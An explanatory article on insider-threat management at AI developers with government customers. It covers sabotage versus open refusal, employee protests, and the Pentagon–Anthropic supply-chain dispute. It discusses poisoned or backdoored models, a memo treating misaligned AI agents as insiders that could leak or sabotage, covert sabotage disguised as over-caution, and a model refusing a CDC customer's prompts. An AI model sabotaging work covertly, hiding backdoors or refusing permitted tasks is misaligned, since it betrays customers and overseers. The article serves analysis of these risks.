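# Insider threat management at AI developers that serve government customers

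## What counts as an insider threat, and how refusal, covert frustration and sabotage differ

An insider threat is the risk that a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information will use that access, knowingly or not, to do harm. Managing the risk means vetting people before they get access, limiting what each person can access, watching for signs of misuse, and giving staff a way to raise objections. Intelligence agencies and their contractors have run formal programs to do this for years. Developers of large AI models now face the same problem because their customers include armed forces and intelligence services.

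US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal for classified work.

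Some employees of AI developers dislike what governments may do with the models they build. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the brief. These employees objected publicly, but someone with the same objection could instead keep quiet and deliberately do the work badly, or damage the product. Employers and government customers who fail to distinguish between these responses will punish honest dissent or overlook real harm, and quite possibly do both.

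### Official definitions

The US government's working definition of an insider threat comes from a 2012 presidential policy, which appears with the executive order behind it in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). Under that policy, an insider is any person with authorized access to a US government resource, whether a building, a network or information. The insider threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". Contractors and subcontractors count as employees. The order also created the interagency National Insider Threat Task Force, whose *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) is still based on the 2012 wording.

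The policy's list of harms starts with espionage, terrorism and unauthorized disclosure, and the policy focuses mainly on leaks of classified information throughout. The harm at the end of the list, "the loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities", matters more for a supplier of AI models, because a model that does its job badly degrades a capability without disclosing anything. A fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force also explicitly names sabotage.

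The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises both private firms and public bodies, uses a wider definition than the 2012 policy. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who "has or had" authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, including people who have left. Its examples include a person who develops the organization's products. Its general definition of an insider threat also covers harm to the organization, whereas the 2012 policy refers to harm to the United States.

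The difference matters for workers such as an engineer without a security clearance who prepares training data in a developer's own office. That engineer may never use a government resource and, on a strict reading, falls outside the 2012 definition, yet can strongly affect how well the government's model works. Under CISA's definition, the engineer is clearly an insider of the developer, though not of the agency.

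Neither definition requires malice. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, from accident, where someone makes a mistake, and counts both as insider threats. *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, from the Pentagon's network agency, DISA, says that unwitting harm can be as serious as malicious harm. Grouping intentional and unintentional harm together makes sense when designing safeguards, because review by a second person catches both typing errors and planted faults, but it is a poor guide to assigning blame.

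Some researchers now count AI agents as insiders too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that a model with access to classified networks can leak or sabotage much as a person can, while most existing rules refer only to "a person". CISA did not adopt this view when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. The new material on AI covers only its use to manipulate or deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

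### Three engineers and four tests

Suppose an intelligence agency orders a model tuned to sort surveillance files so that its analysts read the important ones first. Developers do take orders of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company was the first to provide custom models for national security customers, and he listed intelligence analysis among the uses.

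Suppose three engineers at an AI developer dislike their work on a model that sorts files for a government agency. Adams tells her manager and asks for a transfer. Baker stays on the project but quietly supplies poorer training examples (files labeled with the right answer) than he could. Clark plants a fault meant to make the sorting fail once the agency relies on it.

Adams's conduct is open refusal, which means declining a task, protesting or resigning in a way the employer can see. Baker's is covert frustration, which means secretly slowing work or making a product worse for a customer while appearing to cooperate. Clark's is sabotage, an act meant to damage a system or make it fail. Four questions distinguish these categories and help classify some related acts. The table includes a fourth engineer, Davis, who has no objection to the project and supplies poor examples because he is careless.

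| Act | Does the employer know? | Did the employer authorize the act? | Does the customer get what it was told it would get? | Does the person intend damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal (Adams) | Yes | Asking, yes; refusing an assigned task, perhaps not | Yes, though perhaps late | No |
| Covert frustration (Baker) | No | Each step looks authorized; the purpose is not | No | A worse product, short of failure |
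| Sabotage (Clark) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Honest error (Davis) | Not until someone finds it | The task, yes | No | No |
| Leaking | Usually not | No | Yes | Varies |
| Whistleblowing | Depends on the channel | Not always, but the law may protect it | Yes | No |
| Theft | No | No | Yes | Usually gain, not damage |

Adams's employer knows that she has refused, so it can put someone else on the project, warn the agency of a delay or drop the contract. She is not an insider threat under the official definitions, because she has only withheld her labor and has not used her access to do anything. This is true even if she is the best engineer on the team and the model is worse without her. Whether people who object openly are more likely to turn to covert acts later is a separate question that needs evidence from actual cases.

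Authorization can be hard to judge because a violation sometimes depends on motive. Clark had permission to open the files she altered but not to alter them in that way, so a record of the change is a record of a violation. Baker's job is to choose examples, and no single choice exceeds his authority, so the violation lies entirely in his reasons for choosing them.

The question about the customer turns on what the supplier has disclosed. If the developer tells the agency that the model will refuse certain tasks, and the model then refuses them, the agency has received what it was promised, however much it dislikes the terms. A hidden limit is another matter. (US procurement law has its own wording on sabotage by a supplier, which became the subject of litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.)

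Baker and Clark differ only in intention, and that difference is one of degree. If Baker's examples are so bad that the model misses most of the important files, he has made the system fail, and "covert frustration" no longer describes what he did. Unlike the table, CISA counts deliberate noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures as sabotage, and could well call Baker a saboteur. The two cases are still worth separating because they leave different evidence. Clark leaves something in the system that should not be there, while Baker withholds better work that nobody else may know was possible.

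Leaking, whistleblowing and theft differ from refusal, covert frustration and sabotage because the agency's model keeps working. A leaker passes information to people who have no right to it. A thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run or alter the model. CISA treats taking intellectual property as theft even when the thief created it, so an engineer who takes code she wrote has no special claim to it.

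A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. An employer may consider a disclosure a leak while the person who made it considers it whistleblowing, and which one it is in law depends on what that person revealed and to whom. Under the 2011 executive order, the bodies it set up and the activities it directs "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. So if Baker's colleague reports to an inspector general, through a protected channel, that the agency is using the model unlawfully, a federal insider threat program should not try to identify the source.

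### Work that passes for incompetence

Covert frustration is hard to prove because ordinary work is full of mistakes. The Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, tried to exploit this in its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), which suggested ways ordinary people in enemy-held Europe could hinder the occupier. The CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019) sums up the idea as "teaching people to do their jobs badly".

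Much of the manual concerns physical damage, but it also describes a second kind of simple sabotage, which needed no tools and worked through faulty decisions and an uncooperative attitude. According to the manual, the "human element" already caused accidents, delays and obstruction under normal conditions. The manual therefore advised a saboteur to learn which errors were usual in his line of work and enlarge the existing "margin for error". He was safest with acts that many other people could have committed. He could even risk acts that pointed straight at him if he did so rarely and had a plausible excuse, such as ignorance or over-caution.

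This works even though everyone can see the mistake, because honest mistakes are common enough to hide the motive. Baker's motive is hidden in the same way, since large sets of training examples contain errors, engineers disagree about borderline files, and deadlines force compromises. His examples may be impossible to tell apart from those of Davis, who is just careless.

Measuring the finished model does not settle whether Baker held back, either. If the model finds 86 of every 100 important files, the agency can check that figure with its own test set, if it has one. But to accuse anyone, it would also need to know what a willing Baker would have achieved. That might be 90 or also 86, and no such measurement exists. Proof of intent has to come from a message in which he explains himself, a better set of examples that he had and left out, or a pattern of his work getting worse only for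 this customer. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a simple mistake or a hijacked account. DISA adds that insiders also escape notice because they can do damage in small increments over a long period and because colleagues are reluctant to turn them in.

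The manual recommends sabotaging offices by insisting on proper channels, referring matters to committees, urging caution, demanding written orders and applying every regulation to the letter. A conscientious engineer on a surveillance project might do most of these things in good faith, and a security team would ask for some of them. Two-person authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, slows work down by design. A manager who treats slowness and caution as signs of disloyalty will suspect careful people.

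The comparison with 1944 has limits. The Office of Strategic Services expected each act to be trivial and counted on thousands of people committing them. Baker can act alone because one set of examples shapes the model and every copy carries the result. But the OSS also saw motivation as a serious obstacle. It thought purposeful stupidity was "contrary to human nature" and expected people to lose heart unless they felt part of a large, unseen group. A factory worker under occupation also had no safe way to refuse, whereas Baker can ask for a transfer, as Adams did, or find another employer. That ought to make covert frustration much rarer than open objection among AI engineers, but counting known cases could never confirm this, because successful covert frustration looks like mediocre work.

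### How a model reaches a government customer, and who can alter it

What Baker or Clark could do also depends on how the agency receives its model. There are roughly three routes, which differ in how long the developer's staff have access to the model.

The simplest way for a government customer to use a model is through the public interface, the same commercial service other customers use. The developer runs the model on computers it controls or rents, and its staff can change the service at any time. The commercial version of Claude, for instance, has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene.

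The next route is a government cloud, a hosting service that the government has approved for more sensitive data. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for the highest levels of cloud security below classified work. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March of that year through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. On this route, a partner company with its own insiders sits between the developer and the customer.

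The last route ends on a classified network that the developer cannot reach. Anthropic's part in putting models on Pentagon systems stops at handing the model to the department or to a main contractor, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found on undisputed evidence in August 2026. After that Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. One safeguard on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot affect the model's behavior. The model itself is static. To change it, Anthropic must train a new one to replace it, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use. (These facts did not end the legal dispute: in September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's parallel challenge under a different statute, and that case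 was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.)

A developer can keep some control over a model used for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement for classified settings in which the company controls the "safety stack", the layers of protection around the model. OpenAI says it will run and update the classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Engineers with security clearances will help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers will stay involved. The company presents this as a way to verify that nobody crosses its limits on use, and it may well serve that purpose. The arrangement also lets some OpenAI employees affect a classified system after delivery, which Anthropic's employees cannot do under the arrangement the court described.

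Five parts of the product are open to alteration, and different people can reach each of them.

Engineers and outside workers collect, label and filter the training data before delivery, whichever route the model takes. The customer may also contribute some of the data. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that Pentagon data went into fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialized examples. Baker touches this part.

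The people who can change a model's weights are those who run the training jobs that produce them and those with write access to where the developer stores them. On a hosted service, someone with the right permissions could also replace the weights later. On a network the developer cannot reach, only the customer or its contractor could do that.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in plain language, that a deployed model receives before the user's text. It can be changed in minutes without retraining the model. The developer's product staff write it for a public service, but the contractor or the agency may write its own for a government platform, which moves the risk to different employees.

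The developer's safety staff control the filters, including classifiers of the kind OpenAI describes, on a public service and in OpenAI's classified cloud. Someone who wanted to frustrate a customer could make the filters too strict and again use over-caution as the excuse.

Updates are the remaining point of entry. The developer's release engineers can replace a model or its settings on a hosted service without the customer doing anything, but on the closed network each replacement has to pass the customer's tests again.

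For the invented agency, a closed network means that both Baker and Clark have to act before delivery. This protects the agency, but any flaw they introduce stays in the model until a new one arrives. The developer cannot see how the model performs on real files, so it may never notice that Baker's examples were poor. With a hosted service, the developer can spot and fix problems quickly, but more of its employees can cause them at any time.

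A customer can infer little from a model's refusal to cooperate, as an episode from 2025 shows. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude built for the general public, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in their case against the company, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC itself had suspected malice or even negligence.

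## Employees who refuse openly: Google, Microsoft and OpenAI staff against military work

Adams, the engineer who asked for a transfer off the surveillance project, has many real counterparts. Since 2018 thousands of employees at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed letters, occupied offices or resigned over sales to armed forces. Their employers sometimes gave way and sometimes fired them. These episodes are the best available evidence on whether open objection leads to covert acts, though it is thin.

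### Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. The software was to tag types of objects in the video so that intelligence analysts could narrow their search. The algorithms did not select targets or order strikes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*. A former employee told the Center that colleagues "immediately heard drones" and soon feared they were enabling targeted killing. The fear had some basis, since analysts used the tags to look for potential targets.

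Before the larger protests began, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. One of Bloomberg's sources for *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature after hearing the engineers' objections. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. This is a clear case of open refusal because the engineers declined a particular task, and their managers knew and could plan around them.

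Journalists exposed Google's part in Maven in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees then signed a letter asking Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). At least a dozen people resigned. *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on June 1 that the contract would expire in March 2019 with no follow-on contract.

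Accounts differed from the start on what else Google had conceded. Greene had ruled out similar defense contracts, according to a celebratory email to the petitioners that Bloomberg saw for *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). But several people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not committed to forgo other military AI work. A week later Pichai published AI principles. He pledged that Google would not pursue technology that would "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but said it would keep working with militaries in other ways, as Castelino (2018) noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. That October Google passed up a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the principles.

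Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired, so the Pentagon had nine months' notice. No public account describes any employee doing the remaining work badly.

### Dismissals over Israeli contracts, 2024 and 2025

Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal, with Israel in 2021. Israel wanted local data centers and online storage for its public bodies. To secure these services, the contract barred both companies from shutting them down or denying them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's defense ministry could nonetheless use Google's full set of cloud AI tools, including face detection. The contract forbade Google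 from cutting off the ministry, as some employees wanted it to do.

In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and roughly 20 more within a week, and it kept the contract that the sit-ins opposed. It said everyone it had dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protest, said some had only been bystanders.

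Microsoft also fired protesters but later met part of their demand. In April and May 2025 it dismissed employees who interrupted company events over the Israeli military's use of Azure, its cloud service. In May the company said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure to harm people in Gaza, though it conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August it fired four more employees after protesters camped on its campus and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

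That same month, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. In September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, and he credited the Guardian's reporting. The protests alone had not brought about this change, but they may have made executives more willing to act on the report. The fired employees did not get their jobs back.

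### The letters of 2026

In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI developers to accept an "any lawful use" contract clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon threatened to stop working with it.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees, when Engadget covered it in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. By March 10 it had nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

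OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, though he still wanted a Pentagon deal. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that he announced a deal on February 27, hours after backing Anthropic in public. OpenAI said the agreement contained the limits that Anthropic had sought.

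Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned on March 7. She objected that OpenAI had announced its Pentagon deal "without the guardrails defined", which she called "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. She also wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" and that she had deep respect for Altman. A vetting interview that asked whether she supported the armed forces would not have revealed this objection. Altman later apologized for the deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

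The Pentagon wanted to run Google's Gemini models on classified networks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, spent about two months trying to prevent a deal without limits. Turner (2026) describes the campaign in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also recruited colleagues to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed it too. He used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an oversight body. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

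On April 27, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and one read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

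Turner resigned, and when he published his essay he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. Dean left later in the summer but has not publicly tied his departure to the Pentagon. The April letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter, although the company had roughly doubled in size since then. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously told Beatrice Nolan that many staff did not know about the contract.

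### A resignation and a union drive

Opposition continued at DeepMind's London headquarters. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, worked on using AI to route power more efficiently through electricity grids. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She began posting news articles in internal channels, and by her account the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

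The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, Liguori stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, calls this a "personal sick-out". Liguori formally resigned on October 20. Her months of absence are a borderline case of open refusal. Google knew her views and could see that she was absent, but published accounts leave it unclear whether her managers knew that the absence was a protest. It was not covert frustration, though, because she withheld her labor altogether rather than doing poor work for a customer.

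Liguori then criticized Google publicly, despite a contract clause that barred her for life from disparaging the company. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticized Google.

On November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The application covered roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. At the start of December employees expected a vote soon, but neither union had yet won the right to bargain.

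### The reasons employees gave

Employees in all these protests feared being complicit. Liguori, who worked on power grids and had nothing to do with Google's military contracts, came to describe her work as "building the nice face of the devil", because it made Google look good while other parts of the company served armies. She objected to belonging to the company at all.

Other employees objected to uses that they could not see. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," an unnamed organizer of the April 2026 letter said in a statement quoted by AFP. This is technically sound, since a developer cannot read the prompts on a network it cannot reach. The signatories asked Google to refuse all classified work, even though the company was offering contract language on surveillance and weapons, because they did not believe that anyone outside the Pentagon could check whether the Pentagon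 kept to the terms.

Employees also objected that the rules had changed after they took the job. According to Turner, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on a promise that the military would never use its AI, and Liguori joined in 2023, when the weapons pledge was still in force. Laura Nolan said that such employees had not expected to work for a defense contractor "as suddenly they are". Kalinowski's complaint about haste is related, as is that of the DeepMind researcher who felt that Google had made its deal "in the dark".

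An employer can address several of these grievances without giving up the contract. It can tell staff that it is negotiating, explain the limits before it signs, and avoid pledges that it may later withdraw. These steps would probably have persuaded Kalinowski to stay, but they would not have satisfied Liguori, and engineers would still be unable to see into a classified network however much the employer consulted them.

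### Whether closing open channels leads to covert acts

The usual argument for tolerating protest draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman held that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice), and that loyalty makes them more inclined to stay and speak up. Applying this to insider threats requires further argument, because the book is not about sabotage.

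An employer that fires protesters or deletes their posts makes voice riskier. Unvested shares, or a work visa tied to the job, make exit harder. Neither changes anyone's opinion of the contract. An employee who still thinks the work is wrong but cannot risk speaking up or leaving can either do it properly anyway or only pretend to. If an employer puts enough people in that position, some will pretend, and they will be harder to identify because nobody voices objections any more. In the 1980s the researchers Caryl Rusbult and Dan Farrell added a response of this kind, which they called neglect, to Hirschman's scheme. A neglectful employee stays, says nothing and makes less effort. Neglect is close to covert frustration, except that the employee makes less effort in general, not just on one customer's work.

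The argument is weak because it assumes that people cannot leave, and AI researchers mostly can. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. Turner and Liguori quit when they failed to change Google's mind. The argument ought to apply better to people with fewer options, such as junior staff on visas or the outside workers who label training data, but accounts of these protests include little about them.

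Dissent at Google did become harder for managers to see. Turner understood that the company disapproved of organizing through large internal channels, so he posted his views in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and contacted them privately about his petition. He learned that Google had signed from a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. All of this was harmless, but Google's managers knew less about their staff than they had in 2018. Turner kept the dispute within Google as long as he thought someone might listen, and he avoided the press throughout his campaign because he wanted to change the company from the inside.

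However, some Pentagon officials see a company that gives in to protest as an unreliable supplier. Employees learn that petitions work, and the customer has to plan for the next one. There is good evidence for both effects. People who worked at Google say the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap helped set off the Maven protests, and the organizers of the April 2026 letter took Maven as their model. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The Google signatures on the brief for Anthropic added to their concern.

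Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had similar fears about Anthropic. He worried that a guardrail or a refusal might cut off the software during a fight, and that a rogue developer could "poison the model", according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). A company that gives in to a petition and drops a contract does so openly, and the customer can prepare by hiring several suppliers, as Michael set out to do. But having several suppliers does little to help the customer discover that one has delivered a poisoned model. Signing a petition also doesn't suggest that someone would poison a model, since a person planning to do that has every reason to keep quiet. If a firm used petitions as a watch list, employees would soon stop signing them.

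Punishment did not end the protests. Google fired about 50 people in 2024, and two years later about 1,000 people signed a letter against classified work. The method may have changed from sit-ins to letters, and Google may count that as a success.

The evidence on covert acts is poor. No company or customer has publicly accused anyone in these episodes of secretly undermining a product, but successful attempts would not come to light. Leaks occurred both before and after Google restricted internal discussion, so they do not establish whether silencing employees leads to covert resistance. That claim is plausible but unproven. The claim that protest makes a supplier less dependable has better support, but it concerns companies that withdraw openly, and a customer can guard against that without treating the protesters as insider threats.

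### Reassignment and rights of conscience

An employer can also offer objectors different work. In 2018, Smith wrote in *Technology and the US Military* that Microsoft would keep selling to the Pentagon, but that human resources could help employees who wanted to move to another project or team, for whatever reason. This option is useful, but it depends on a vacancy and gives employees no right to refuse work.

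The DeepMind organizers want a collective agreement that includes the right to decline projects on ethical grounds, particularly technology that lets armed forces automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. According to Steinhorn, management's legal position is that staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on. UK law gives the company some support. Compulsory union recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more, so the organizers could win their ballot and still not get the clause.

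Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff with a conscientious objection decline to take part in abortions, except where treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court limited this right to people with a hands-on role, so it did not cover two senior midwives who objected to supervising staff who took part in abortions.

A similar line would be hard to draw around a general-purpose model. An engineer can decline to build an air gap or a tool for tagging drone video, but a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning does so for the Pentagon and everyone else. The anonymous DeepMind researcher worried that "the things I've pushed to improve" might harm people. Moving to another part of the Gemini team would not remove that worry, and Liguori was already working on power grids when she decided to leave. Reassignment suits someone like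 Baker, who is tuning a model for a single agency. It would spare him the work he objects to and end his access to the agency's training data.

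## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a supplier's refusal treated as a risk of sabotage

Anthropic's executives themselves refused the Pentagon's terms, whereas at Google and OpenAI employees had to petition executives who wanted Pentagon contracts. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from certain federal systems and contracts. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the designation unprecedented. Both laws the Pentagon invoked list sabotage first among the dangers they cover, but the Pentagon offered no evidence that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. It argued that a supplier that openly refuses some uses of its product might later disable or corrupt it. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether that argument is enough to justify the designation.

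### From contract to ban

Relations were good at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In July 2025 Anthropic won its two-year agreement with the Pentagon, and in August it arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

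Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from early December. Amodei agreed to give up most restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

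On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. From then on Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general policy.

That month US forces also carried out a raid in Venezuela. An Anthropic executive raised Claude's part in the operation with a software vendor that supports the Pentagon, and Michael heard about it. He later said the executive had questioned whether this use of Claude was proper. It is unclear what the executive said. The California court found no evidence showing whether the concern was about law, morality or Claude's competence, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

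Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private companies' output for national defense.

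Amodei replied on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterward and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a boycott.

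The formal determination is dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

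Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which the company distinguished in its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026). A provision of the 2011 defense authorization act covers national security systems, and Anthropic sued in California over its use. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology across the government, and challenges to its use go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

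Anthropic largely won one case and lost the other. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company two to one on September 25.

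Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force until the court agrees.

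### What the Pentagon feared

In the interview that Ma reported, Michael described a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realized how much they relied on a single AI supplier. They had no replacement if that supplier's software stopped during a fight. That dependence made it alarming when one of the supplier's executives asked about a past operation, even if the executive only wanted information.

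Michael's four-page memo of March 2 gave the formal reasoning. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. In his view, the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system). He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

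He then said the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for what he called an approval role in operations, used the negotiations for publicity, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Michael later traced the "approval role" to a December 4 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage terms. Still, it is a real problem if an officer has to call a company for permission during an attack, even if the company meant the offer as a concession.

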